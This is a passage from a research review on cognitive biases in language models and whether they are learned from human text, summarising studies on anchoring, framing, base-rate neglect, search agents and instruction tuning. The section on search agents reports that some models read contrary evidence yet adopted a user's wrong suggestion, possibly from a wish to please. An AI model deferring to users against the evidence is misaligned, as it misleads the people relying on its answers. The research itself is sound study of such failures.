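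$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.95}{0.05 \times 0.5} = 19$$

so the well-dressed person is the therapist 95% of the time. Representativeness was one of the two biases with the highest rates in the survey. The other was the gambling test for "prospect theory bias", which has a similar problem.

*Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) tested eight models from 2024 for nine biases taken from the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues. Average scores ranged from 0.34 to 0.44, but these are absolute values, so they don't show the direction of the bias.

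In seven of the eight models in this study, a neutral remark from the user before the question raised the bias score by 0.02 to 0.09. A remark that showed a bias usually brought the score back down a little. The models also didn't adopt the user's particular bias. For example, a user who reasoned from a misleading frame didn't make the model especially prone to framing. Because the scores ignore direction, part of the rise could come from less consistent answers rather than a stronger bias in one direction.

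### Anchoring

In the experiment that made anchoring famous, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. Those who saw 65 gave higher estimates. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) adapted this into a prompt that said the wheel had landed on 65, then asked whether the percentage was larger or smaller than 65 and what the model's best guess was. Valencia-Clavijo used this prompt only as a check, because models have probably read about the original experiment. He based his results on similar questions about other groups of countries, some with 10 and 65 and some with new pairs of numbers. Most of the shifts in six small open models were in the same direction as people's.

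Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, compared anchoring in models with human figures from earlier research. They asked models, for instance, whether Norway has more or fewer than 2,500 fjords, and then how many it has. The anchoring index for people is around 0.4 to 0.6, meaning that their estimates move about half as far as the anchors do. GPT-4o scored 0.34, and two reasoning models, Qwen3 235B and DeepSeek-R1, scored 0.32 and 0.28. A Llama model with a billion parameters scored 0.62.

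Huang's team also put an irrelevant number before some questions, such as a slot machine stopping on 114 before a question about a pelican's weight. This had a marked effect on far fewer questions, 13% for GPT-4o and 5% for Qwen3. One reason could be that "more or fewer than 2,500?" sounds like a hint about the answer, unlike a slot machine result. Both measures count shifts away from the anchor as well as towards it, so they probably overstate the anchor's pull.

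Jhang's November 2026 study tested newer models: OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at a low and a high reasoning setting, and two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 8B. Most of the anchoring tests were hard to interpret because the models already knew the answers. In a trial run with no anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol got 80% of the estimates right. Someone who knows a mountain's height has no reason to be swayed by a random number, so an anchoring index of zero would reflect good memory and wouldn't show how the model behaves when it is unsure. Jhang therefore set aside the formal anchoring tests for GPT-6.1 Sol and both Gemini settings, and reported their scores only descriptively.

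Sonnet 5.5 knew 70% of the answers in the trial, and its test went ahead. Its anchoring index for random numbers was 0.02, with a likely range from −0.07 to 0.10, which is well below the human figure. GPT-6.1 Sol scored −0.03. When the same numbers supposedly came from a reliable source, the indices rose to about 0.49 for Sonnet 5.5 and 0.43 for GPT-6.1 Sol, so both models could still be influenced by a number that deserved some weight. Gemini at its high setting hardly reacted to either kind of number, as expected of a model that knew the answers. The two open models' estimates were so scattered that their results are consistent with anything from no anchoring to a great deal.

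### Framing

The strongest recent evidence of framing effects comes from Chandramouli and Gernand's outbreak scenario. When given no extra information to read, all six models were swayed by the framing in the same direction as people. All six were swayed more than students who read little or none of the extra information, though the students' figure comes from less controlled conditions.

Kraishan found the reversed framing effect using different scenarios and models, and five items are too few to establish a general reversal. But the contrast is a reason not to treat "the framing effect" as one fixed property of a model.

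Knipper and colleagues used a framing question that, unlike the outbreak scenario, has a correct answer. The choice is between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon's patients survive 89% of the time, so a model that chooses the second has been swayed by the more positive wording. Across all the framing questions, Microsoft's small Phi-3.5-mini gave the biased answer 74% of the time, compared with 18% for the company's larger phi-4 and 15% for Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B.

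A follow-up by Jhang used a problem whose right answer can be calculated. A population is 60% group A and 40% group B, and the prompt gives either each group's success rate or its failure rate. If the success rates are 50% and 40%, the overall success rate is $0.6 \times 50 + 0.4 \times 40 = 46\%$, whichever rates the prompt gives. The gap between a model's answers to the two versions depended partly on the reply format. When models already had to list several estimates, asking them to attach a weight to each widened the gap by about 4 points on average.

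### Base-rate neglect

Suppose that 1% of a factory's parts are faulty. A scanner flags 90% of the faulty parts and 10% of the good ones. If it flags a part chosen at random, how likely is the part to be faulty? People often give an answer close to 90%, because they overlook how rare faults are. The right answer is:

$$\frac{0.01 \times 0.9}{0.01 \times 0.9 + 0.99 \times 0.1} \approx 8.3\%$$

Jhang wrote new scenarios of this kind with base rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, for which the correct answers are 8.3%, 50% and 79.4%. In the trial run, all six model set-ups, including the small Qwen3 8B, answered all 48 questions correctly to within a percentage point. Jhang set the planned tests aside too, because they had nothing left to detect. In the main run, the models' answers again changed with the base rate almost exactly as Bayes' rule requires.

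People do much better at these problems when the probabilities are rewritten as counts, such as 9 faulty and 99 good parts among the 108 that the scanner flags. The rewriting made no difference to the models, because they already answered correctly when given probabilities. So even the weakest of the three claims, that models make the same error as people, is false when a problem lists its numbers clearly.

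Models do less well when the numbers are part of a story. In a small pilot by Jhang, GPT-4o-mini's answers to such problems were off by 11 points on average and Qwen3 8B's by 30 points. Neither model wrote out its reasoning. The pilot had only four problems in each condition, and an error of 30 points could come from bad arithmetic as easily as from neglecting the base rate. Nobody has yet shown that the newest models are equally good at finding a base rate that the problem doesn't state.

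### The conjunction fallacy

The best comparison with people is *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5* (Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills, 2026). It uses answers that 553 Americans gave shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Each person judged 78 probabilities, such as the chance that Joe Biden would win Ohio, that he would win Missouri, and that he would win both. GPT-5 answered the same questions 553 times, each time in the role of one participant, with that person's age, gender, education and home state.

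A conjunction can't be more probable than either of its parts. People broke this rule in 58.5% of their judgments of conjunctions, and GPT-5 broke it in 18.8%. In 37% of the human violations, the person rated the conjunction as more likely than each of its parts. GPT-5 did this in only 0.5% of its cases, so when it broke the rule, the probability it gave the conjunction nearly always fell between those it gave the two parts.

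The study also covered the disjunction fallacy, which is rating "A or B" as less likely than A or B alone. People who often committed one fallacy were no more likely to commit the other, with a correlation of 0.03. In GPT-5 the correlation was 0.97. Imannezhad and colleagues take this as a sign that one underlying process produces both errors in the model. A possible candidate is an identity from probability theory:

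$$P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$$

Probabilities must satisfy $P(A \text{ and } B) + P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B)$. If GPT-5's estimates follow this rule but put the conjunction 5 points above $P(B)$, they must put the disjunction 5 points below $P(A)$. Each conjunction fallacy then comes with a disjunction fallacy of the same size, which fits GPT-5's rates for the two fallacies, 18.8% and 18.7%, well. People's estimates didn't add up in this way. For the four possible combinations of results in two states, their estimates missed the required total of 100% by 125 points on average, while GPT-5's missed it by about a tenth of a point.

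People and GPT-5 therefore make the same error at different rates and in different patterns. The 18.8% may overstate how often GPT-5 itself makes the error, because the prompt asked for quick first impressions from an imagined voter and the researchers showed the model only its seven latest answers, to imitate human memory. GPT-5 also knew who had won the election, which the people didn't.

*OptimismBench* (2026) found even fewer violations of the conjunction rule in leading models. In English, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never broke the rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. But following the conjunction rule doesn't guarantee coherent probabilities in general. The same models broke a less well-known rule, that a judged probability should keep moving in one direction as a dose increases, in 28% to 33% of cases.

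Jhang used character sketches like the one in the Linda problem. In one, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a field guide and lists every bird he sees, and the model estimates the chance that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol said 2%. A conjunction can't be more likely than either of its parts. When the models rated each statement in a separate conversation, GPT-6.1 Sol and Sonnet 5.5 followed this rule on average, rating the conjunction about 1.5 percentage points below its less likely part. The open models rated it higher than that part, by 10 points for gpt-oss-120b and 13 for Qwen3 8B. These averages can hide violations on single items.

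The open models' excess disappeared when one prompt asked for all the probabilities together, whereas people make the mistake in the Linda problem even with both statements in front of them. This is another case where models make a human-like error under different conditions from people.

The most extreme result comes from *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026), which tested a model called Jev. On the original conjunction task, Jev chose correctly in all 500 attempts. On an edited version with the same logical structure, it chose wrongly in all 500, and reversing the order of the options never changed its choice. This comparison covers only two prompts, but the result is hard to explain if Jev was applying the conjunction rule to the original task. It is likelier that Jev had seen the original puzzle in training, since the puzzle is so well known.

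### Confirmation bias when agents search

Knipper and colleagues tested confirmation bias with questions such as one in which a patient assumes a fever is flu, hears from the doctor that it might be strep throat, and must decide which medicine to ask for. The two Microsoft models gave the biased answer about 1% of the time, and QwQ-32B gave it 10% of the time. But human confirmation bias also affects where people look for evidence, and these questions can't test that because they supply all the evidence.

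Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, studied models that do their own searching. For each question, the agents searched a separate collection of 19 to 29 very short documents about invented people and events, rather than the live web. They had a keyword search tool and a limit of eight searches or document openings. One question asks who wrote the Tannerholt Meridian Tables, and the documents support two candidates. In the biased version, the user wrongly suggests that the author is Maren Corvane, admits to being unsure and asks the agent to check.

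The table shows confirmation bias as the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, when agents receive the suggestion. It also shows how much less often, with the suggestion, their search results included a document supporting the right answer, and how much less often they opened one.

| Model | Accuracy lost | Opposing evidence found less often | Opposing evidence opened less often |
|---|---|---|---|
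| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 | 55.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 | 42.5 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 | 32.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 | 7.0 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 | −1.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 | −0.5 |

The same loss of accuracy could have different causes. The two GPT-5.6 models mostly failed at the search itself. Luna tended to put the suggested name, such as "Maren Corvane", into its queries, so the keyword search returned documents about that candidate. When Sol did open a document for the right candidate, it never adopted the user's answer. Qwen3-Next usually had the opposing evidence in its results but didn't open it. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax often read the evidence and still went along with the user.

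Luna's behaviour resembles the human habit of searching for what one already believes, but it may have a simpler cause. Xiao and Yu point out that their design can't separate a preference for supporting evidence from a habit of repeating the user's words in a query. Trust in the user, or a wish to please, would also produce the losses. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the agents had to state their own hypothesis before searching, which favours these explanations. Unlike people, who favour their own beliefs, these models were more reliably misled by someone else's. The comparison is imperfect, since an agent's own guess about an invented person isn't always wrong.

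Telling the agents to look for evidence against their leading hypothesis helped some of them. GLM-5's accuracy rose by 30 points although it opened hardly any more opposing documents, so the instruction must have changed how it used what it read. MiniMax opened more opposing documents, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points.

### Search order and dead ends

Xiao and Yu also tested what they call anchoring, although their test involves no numbers. The first page of search results held one document for the right candidate and one for the wrong candidate, and only their order changed. Listing the wrong candidate's document first made nine of the ten models more likely to adopt that candidate, by between 8 and 66 points. The tenth, Claude Fable 5, failed to respond so often that no firm conclusion was possible. When the models received all the evidence in full at the start, order had a detectable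 effect on only one.

An agent in this test had only three actions, enough to run one search and open two documents. If it opened both relevant documents, it had one supporting each candidate. Search engines normally put the better result first, so using the order to break a tie isn't obviously irrational. Claude Opus 5's behavior partly fits this explanation. It never adopted the wrong candidate after opening the document for the right one, but did so 43% of the time when it hadn't opened that document. MiniMax's behavior is harder to justify, because it adopted the wrong candidate in 66% of cases even after reading the document for the right one.

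In the sunk cost test, agents began with a record of ten searches along a trail that led nowhere, while control runs began with ten equally long but irrelevant searches. Seven models were 4 to 17 points less likely to try the productive trail after the dead end than after the irrelevant searches. Qwen3-Next was 63.5 points less likely, and MiniMax showed no effect.

In people, the sunk-cost effect is stronger among those who chose the failing course themselves. Xiao and Yu tested models for this by describing identical earlier work as either the agent's own or another assistant's. No model showed a detectable difference. This counts against models sharing this human pattern and leaves open the simpler explanation that a model tends to continue whatever kind of text its context already contains. Ownership had a larger effect on models' confidence in their answers.

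In Kraishan's vignettes, by contrast, all seven models tended to oppose putting more into a failing project. A model may recommend abandoning a failing project that someone describes to it, yet persist with a failing approach in its own work.

### Hindsight

Once people know how something turned out, they overestimate how likely they would have thought it beforehand. Jhang tested models for this with 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In an invented example, a man leaves a full glass at the edge of a table. The model first estimates the chance that the glass will fall. In a separate conversation, it is told that the glass fell and is asked how likely this looked from the situation alone.

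The table shows how many percentage points higher the second estimate was than the first. The prompts for the middle and last columns contained the same backward-looking question, but only the middle column's prompt included an instruction to set the outcome aside.

| Model | Told to set the outcome aside | No such instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | −2.3 | +46.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | −3.2 | +0.8 |
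| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low setting | −1.9 | +9.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high setting | −4.0 | −3.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.0 | +49.6 |
| Qwen3 8B | −7.8 | +46.4 |

When told to ignore the outcome, all four set-ups of the commercial models gave slightly lower estimates after learning it, the reverse of the human bias. They may have overcorrected, but that can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini at its high setting also gave lower estimates without the instruction. Jhang doesn't settle on a cause and notes that the situations come from a public collection, which the models may have seen in training. The planned tests covered only a shift in the human direction, so the reversal still needs its own test.

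A 46-point rise is in the same direction as human hindsight bias but is too large to accept at face value as that bias. GPT-6.1 Sol may have read the question as asking whether the glass fell, in which case an answer close to 100% is sensible. If so, the instruction worked mainly by clarifying the question. Jhang also cites work by Matsuura and colleagues in which knowing about later events shifted models' judgments of patients' medical timelines in a way consistent with hindsight bias, so the bias may survive in tasks where the outcome is only one detail among many.

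### Status quo and defaults

People tend to keep what they have and to accept preselected options. Jhang wrote 32 scenarios about everyday decisions, such as software settings, insurance extras and subscriptions, and asked for the probability that one of two options was better for the person in the scenario. In one version, that option was the person's current arrangement, and in another, the alternative was. Another pair of versions varied which option was preselected.

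None of the tests confirmed an effect. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the label "current" moved the estimate by −0.3 points and preselection by exactly 0. The likely range for the first figure is −0.9 to 0, so any status quo preference this design could detect must be tiny. The results for the two open models are much less precise and are consistent with shifts of several points in either direction. All the models responded strongly to advice from someone who knew the person's circumstances, so they weren't ignoring the added sentences.

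The design removed good reasons to keep a default. The prompts stated that the current or preselected option had been chosen by chance and that switching cost nothing. Real defaults often reflect what suits most people, and people may carry that assumption into experiments where it doesn't hold. The models also judged what was best for someone else instead of choosing for themselves. Earlier studies left more of these reasons in place, and their results conflict. Jhang recounts that models preferred change on average in Malberg and colleagues' study but preferred the status quo in Horton and colleagues' study.

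### Loss aversion

A person who turns down a coin toss that would win $150 or lose $100 is usually showing loss aversion, because the loss would feel worse than the larger gain would feel good. Knipper and colleagues tested models for a broader bias they call prospect theory bias, after Kahneman and Tversky's theory of how people choose between gambles. In their example, the model can take 100 coins for certain or a gamble with an 80% chance of winning 200 coins and a 20% chance of losing 50. The gamble is worth 150 coins on average, and taking the certain 100 counts as biased. Phi-4 gave the biased answer to 26% of these questions, QwQ-32B to 36% and Phi-3.5-mini to 49%.

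Loss aversion alone wouldn't lead anyone to refuse this gamble. If losses count $\lambda$ times as much as gains, its value is:

$$0.8 \times 200 - \lambda \times 0.2 \times 50 = 160 - 10\lambda$$

Estimates for people often put $\lambda$ at about 2, which makes the gamble worth 140 coins, still well above the certain 100. A loss would have to count more than six times as much as a gain before the certain option became better. A model that refuses the gamble is more likely to be avoiding risk or overvaluing certainty, both of which prospect theory also describes in people. Avoiding risk isn't necessarily an error, because no one has to maximise their average number of coins.

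To isolate loss aversion, researchers would need a second version of each gamble with the same spread of outcomes but no losses. They could create one by, for example, adding 50 coins to every outcome. The benchmark used by Weerasekara and colleagues pairs its loss aversion questions with controls, but their averages combine nine biases and ignore the direction of each bias. It is still unknown whether the models of late 2026 weigh losses more heavily than gains.

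### Belief bias

"All flowers need water. Roses need water. Therefore roses are flowers." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow from the premises. The same argument about dogs would conclude that dogs are flowers. People accept the argument about roses more readily, although the two have the same form. A prompt can give a model one of these arguments and ask whether the conclusion follows.

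The closest finding in models is the "content effect", in which they have more trouble reasoning about abstract or unfamiliar subjects than about familiar ones. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) lists it among the biases that models share with people. The survey cites 2024 work by Lampinen and colleagues for this finding and gives no figures for newer models.

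A content effect is broader than belief bias. A model might do badly on an argument about invented creatures because the words are unfamiliar, even if no belief favours the wrong answer. A clean test would include both valid and invalid arguments, each with believable and unbelievable conclusions. People are especially prone to accept invalid arguments when the conclusions are believable. The evidence so far makes it likely that models err in the same direction, but doesn't show how much of this error remains in the leading models.

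### Omission bias in moral choices

Suppose a disease will kill 10 in 10,000 children, and a vaccine prevents it but kills 5 in 10,000 through side effects. Many people would rather not vaccinate, although more children die that way, because they feel more responsible for a death they cause than for one they fail to prevent. A model could be tested for this bias by asking whether it recommends the vaccine.

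In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that models favoured inaction in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. This is one of the few cases in which a model's bias runs in the same direction as people's and is stronger on matched questions. Most of the models also leaned towards answering "no" however the question was put, a bias that people didn't show.

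The tendency to say "no" makes omission bias hard to measure. If the question is "Would you give the vaccine?", a model with this tendency appears to prefer inaction. If the question is "Would you withhold the vaccine?", the same model appears to prefer action. A researcher who used only the first wording would mistake the tendency for omission bias. Asking both ways separates the two, because only a model with a real omission bias would choose inaction under both wordings. *OMIT the Action* (2026) addresses this problem with a measure of omission bias designed not to depend on how the question is framed.

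That paper also measures the bias "under philosophical disagreement", and people do disagree about whether preferring inaction is an error. Someone who counts only the deaths will regard refusing the vaccine as an error. But many moral traditions hold that causing harm is worse than allowing it, so a preference for inaction can be a considered position. A model that gives opposite recommendations for the two wordings is inconsistent on either view.

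## Do models copy their biases from people?

Models copy some of their biases from people, but copying probably isn't the whole explanation. When a prompt describes how people behave, some models shift their own answers the same way. The pretrained model also influences an assistant's pattern of biases more than the instruction examples that developers add later do. But no experiment has shown that human errors in the training text cause most of these biases, and other explanations predict many of the same results.

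### What copying predicts

The usual explanation is that models learn to write like the people who wrote their training text, and those people are biased. Marin-Llobet and colleagues point to word embeddings, which predate chatbots and represent each word as a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it. These embeddings reproduced the implicit associations that psychologists measure in people. Song and colleagues list pretraining text as one of three root causes of cognitive biases in models. The other two are the network's design, including causal masking, and training on the judgments of human raters, who are also biased.

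A model could pick up a bias from people's ordinary writing, such as reviews in which shoppers defend a poor purchase, or from descriptions of the bias, such as psychology papers. Either way, copying leads to four predictions:

- The errors should lean in the human direction.
- They should largely be in place after pretraining and survive a change of instruction data.
- Changing what the text shows about people should change the bias, and a model that has read nothing by people shouldn't have it.
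- A condition that affects people should affect the model only if the text records it. Tired people may be easier to sway, but writers rarely mention how tired they were.

Even if copying people is the only cause of a model's bias, the bias can be larger than people's, depending on how the software picks answers. Suppose that 60% of the people in the training text choose the safe option. A model that matches the text will choose it 60% of the time if the software samples answers in proportion to their probabilities, but every time if the software always takes the most probable answer.

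### Similar limits, similar errors

People and models might instead arrive at the same errors separately, because both have to solve similar problems with limited means. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, found that models' probability judgments broke the rules of probability in systematic, human-like ways. They draw a parallel with the Bayesian Sampler, a theory of human judgment. It holds that a person judging a probability calls a few cases to mind, counts those in which the event happens, and moves the result towards the middle because a few cases are weak evidence. If the event happens in $k$ of $N$ cases, the estimate is:

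$$\frac{k+\beta}{N+2\beta}$$

Here $\beta$ sets how far the estimate moves. With 10 cases and $\beta = 1$, an event that happens in none of them still gets a probability of $1/12$, or 8%. This judge's estimates for four outcomes that cover every possibility add up to $14/12$, or 117%, instead of 100%.

Zhu and Griffiths also asked for the same judgment repeatedly. As with people, the answers varied most when their average was near the middle of the scale and least when it was near either end. The sampler predicts this, but so would many other theories. If a judge's answers average 2%, they can't vary much, because none of them can be below zero.

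Later results fit the sampler less well. In the election study by Imannezhad and colleagues, GPT-5's estimates for four such outcomes added up to within about a tenth of a percentage point of 100%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on the law of total probability, by which the chance of an event must equal the weighted average of its chances under each possible circumstance. The most coherent model did about 4.5 times as well as the least coherent. The persistent errors were specific to particular questions, whereas a shortage of samples should affect all questions with similar probabilities similarly.

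A more direct challenge to the copying explanation comes from a network trained only on arithmetic. In *Language Models Trained to do Arithmetic Predict Human Risky and Intertemporal Choice*, Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2024) trained a tiny language model on a million equations, such as 0.5 × 100 = 50. A rational gambler needs the same arithmetic to value a bet, multiplying each payoff by its probability and adding up the results. The researchers then wrote gambles from earlier experiments as arithmetic, fed them to the network and recorded its internal activity. This activity could account for 71% of the variation in people's choices across about 13,000 gambling problems, compared with 21% for the same network before training. When half of the training equations had answers with the wrong sign, the figure was 61%.

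Copying from text can't explain that match. But the network never chose a gamble, so it had no bias of its own. Instead, a statistical model used the network's activity to predict human choices. Fitting such a model to human data creates some of the likeness, since even the untrained network reached 21%. Zhu and colleagues emphasise that the match was best when the sums used realistic numbers, such as amounts distributed like debits from British bank accounts. The advantage was small, since evenly spread numbers gave 69%. The experiment makes it plausible that a model could develop human-like choices without human text, but it doesn't show a model doing so.

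### Failing to check the source

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, attribute many biases to a missing check on information. In people, metacognitive myopia means using information accurately while overlooking where it came from and whether it is valid. Scholten and colleagues think that models lack both halves of the remedy: monitoring, which notices that information is unreliable, and control, which corrects for it. They expect five symptoms:

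- giving weight to invalid sources
- treating repetition as extra evidence
- neglecting base rates
- favouring whatever the text mentions most often
- confusing a trend in a whole population with the trend in each of its groups.

In one example of repetition, three collections of text about military spending all contain the same four arguments for an increase and the same two against. Four more arguments against it appear once each. A careful reader counts each argument once and finds four for and six against. A model that gives weight to every appearance gets 12 for and 10 against, so it leans toward an increase.

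On this account, biased text does harm because nothing in the model discounts it, and cleaning up the text leaves that underlying problem in place. The idea is useful, but it was proposed without a new experiment to test it, and recent models don't show all the biases it predicts. Jhang found that GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 followed a number from a reliable source and almost ignored a random one, and that the newest models used stated base rates almost perfectly. However, these tests concern information in a prompt, so they don't show whether training gives less weight to an unreliable web page.

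### Errors that come from predicting words

Some errors may come from the training task and resemble human biases only by coincidence. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) compares these errors to people's back pain and love of fatty food, which come from a mismatch between what our bodies adapted to and how we live now. Models adapted to predicting internet text, so the paper predicts that the probability of an answer will affect their accuracy even on tasks where probability should be irrelevant, such as forming an acronym from a list of words. It predicts a smaller effect from the probability of the question.

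An old riddle shows how such an error can look like a human one. A father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon who is about to operate on his son says, "that boy is my son". The intended answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) describes models giving this answer even when the riddle said that the mother had died in the crash. The models seem to have jumped to a conclusion, as a hurried person might, but they may just have produced the words that usually follow the riddle. Belief bias could arise in the same way. "Roses are flowers" is a much more common statement than "roses are dogs", so a model might accept it as a conclusion because the words are familiar.

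If models copy their biases from people, they should make errors where people do. If the errors come from word prediction, models should also make them on tasks that people find easy, whenever the right answer is an unusual piece of text. Results on the sheep version of the Monty Hall puzzle fit word prediction better, because several models gave the well-known solution to the original puzzle, which few people find by themselves.

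### Instruction tuning strengthens some biases

If models copy biases during pretraining, the biases should be visible before post-training. Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Instructed to Bias*, compared pretrained models with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example replies to instructions. One of these, the GPT-3.5 model in the table below, had also learned from human ratings. They tested belief bias and two others:

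- The certainty effect is an extra attraction to a sure thing. People often prefer $3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of $4,000, but switch to the larger prize when both chances are a quarter as large, at 25% and 20%.
- The decoy effect occurs when adding a clearly worse product makes a similar but better one more popular.

The table shows bias scores before and after tuning, with positive scores in the human direction:

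| Bias | GPT-3 → GPT-3.5 | T5 → Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B → Instruct version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.00 → 0.67 | 0.09 → 0.17 | 0.03 → 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | 0.00 → 0.21 | −0.03 → 0.50 | 0.01 → 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.04 → 0.65 | 0.03 → 0.39 | 0.05 → 0.31 |
| Decoy for the dearer product | −0.15 → −0.02 | 0.02 → −0.18 | 0.03 → 0.24 |
| Decoy for the cheaper product | −0.17 → 0.08 | −0.15 → 0.20 | −0.05 → −0.03 |

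The certainty effect and belief bias grew in all three families, while the decoy results were mixed. The belief bias score measures how many more arguments a model judges correctly when belief and logic agree than when the argument is about made-up things. A model with no belief bias would also get a positive score if it struggled with invented words.

Pretraining may have left a bias that the low scores before tuning don't show. A pretrained model that barely responds to the question will give much the same answers to both versions and score close to zero. So tuning could create the bias, or it could make the model answer well enough for an existing tendency to show.

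### Swapping the instruction data

In their 2025 study, Itzhak and colleagues tried to separate those possibilities by swapping the instruction data of two models:

1. They chose OLMo 7B and T5 11B, whose instruction data are public. After their original tuning, the two leaned in opposite directions on some biases. OLMo scored −0.13 on the certainty effect and T5 scored 0.17. On belief bias with valid arguments, the scores were −0.32 and 0.50.
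2. They tuned each pretrained model on its own instruction data three times, with different random seeds. Some biases were near zero in one run and much larger in another. The averages over three runs had correlations of 0.49 and 0.59 with the scores of the original assistants, so chance mattered but didn't erase the pattern.
3. They swapped the data, tuning OLMo on the examples used for T5 and T5 on the examples used for OLMo, again with three seeds each.
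4. They described every resulting model by its scores on 32 biases and measured how far apart the models were.

Models should cluster by instruction data if that data causes their biases, and by pretrained version if pretraining does. The table compares these two groupings with a random one. The silhouette score is close to 1 when groups are tight and well separated, and close to 0 when they overlap.

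| Grouping | Average distance within groups | Average distance between groups | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same pretrained model | 1.18 | 1.33 | 0.10 |
| Same instruction data | 1.24 | 1.28 | 0.03 |
| Random | 1.25 | 1.27 | 0.01 |

The pretrained model matters more to a model's biases than the instruction data, but its effect is small in absolute terms. Models with different pretrained versions had bias scores 12% further apart than models that shared one, compared with a 4% difference for instruction data. Even when models are grouped by pretrained version, the silhouette score is near zero, so knowing the pretrained model would leave most of the variation in bias scores unexplained. The results therefore give less support to Itzhak and colleagues' broader conclusion that biases come mainly from pretraining.

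Their method of tuning may have made pretraining look more influential than it is, because it adjusted a small set of added numbers and left the original model unchanged. To check this, they examined versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B that other developers had tuned in full, either on the same instruction data as OLMo or on another set, ShareGPT. Those models also grouped better by pretrained version than by instruction data.

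The 2023 and 2025 findings are compatible. Suppose two pretrained models both score 0 on some bias. After tuning on either set of instructions, one scores about 0.4 and the other about −0.2. Tuning was necessary for the bias to appear, as the 2023 study suggests, but the pretrained model determined its direction, as in the 2025 study. Itzhak and colleagues call this hidden tendency a latent bias, which they infer from the models' answers and haven't measured directly.

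Neither study shows that the tendency came from human errors in the text. OLMo and T5 differ in size, network design and pretraining text, and the swap can't separate the effects of these differences. Both models also learned from human writing, so if each had copied the same human habit, they should have leaned the same way, but they leaned in opposite directions on the certainty effect. Neither study covered the long training on tasks with checked answers that produces a reasoning model, so the balance between pretraining and post-training may be different in the leading models of late 2026.

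### Do models imitate the behaviour they read about?

A researcher can test copying more directly by changing what a model reads about people. Yechiam and Tarabeih did this in prompts to GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 72B, both from 2024. They invented two currencies, Tenits and Tanas, with an exchange rate of one to one. In one experiment they told the models about real preferences between the currencies, such as people choosing 11 Tenits over 12 Tanas. In another, they told the models that people preferred 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas, which doesn't show a preference for either currency because 12 Tenits are worth more.

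The models then chose between a sure payment in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal chances. They took the sure payment more often when it was in the currency people had chosen, and the uninformative choices had roughly the same effect as the real preferences. GPT-4o stated in every reply that people preferred that currency. The effect shrank when following people meant accepting a smaller payment. With real preferences, 37.5% of the runs followed people's choice of currency when the sure payment was 10, but only 17% did when it was 5.

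The mistake may be more reasonable than it seems, because both prompts also stated that people "tend to treat them differently", which suggests a preference regardless of the examples. People might well have drawn the same conclusion, but the study had no human participants, so it did not test this.

In a third experiment, the prompt described people who either avoided losses or sought gains. Both models shifted towards the behaviour described, by about as much when the description covered 43 people as when it covered 10,583. This is what Scholten and colleagues would expect of a judge that doesn't check the quality of its information.

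The last experiment gave the models abstracts of three real papers on loss aversion, which estimated that people weigh a loss 1.96, 1.31 and 1.07 times as much as an equal gain. Yechiam is an author of the paper with the lowest estimate. With no abstract, GPT-4o behaved as if losses counted 1.09 times as much as gains. That figure was 1.79 after it read the abstract with the highest estimate and 1.04 after the one with the lowest. Qwen's figure varied much less, from 1.05 to 1.17. When GPT-4o read the full papers instead, its figures were 1.08 and 1.52.

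Yechiam and Tarabeih conclude that research on biases can become a self-fulfilling prophecy. But their prompt told the models to answer using only the information provided, which was solely about how people weigh losses, so a model that followed the instruction could hardly have answered differently. The experiment also changed the context rather than the training data. An abstract can dominate an answer when it is in the prompt, but it would be a tiny part of the pretraining data.

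A better test would use a model whose training text ended before psychologists described these biases. Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026), in *Time Machine Experiments*, describe one such model, Talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and learned only from English text published before 1930. They used it to study how people see the past and did not test it for biases. If Talkie showed anchoring, the papers on anchoring couldn't be the cause, though ordinary writing from before 1930 still could. A negative result would be harder to interpret, because Talkie is also smaller and less capable than current models. Yakura and colleagues point out that no available model differs from Talkie only in its training cutoff date.

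### Looking for biases inside the model

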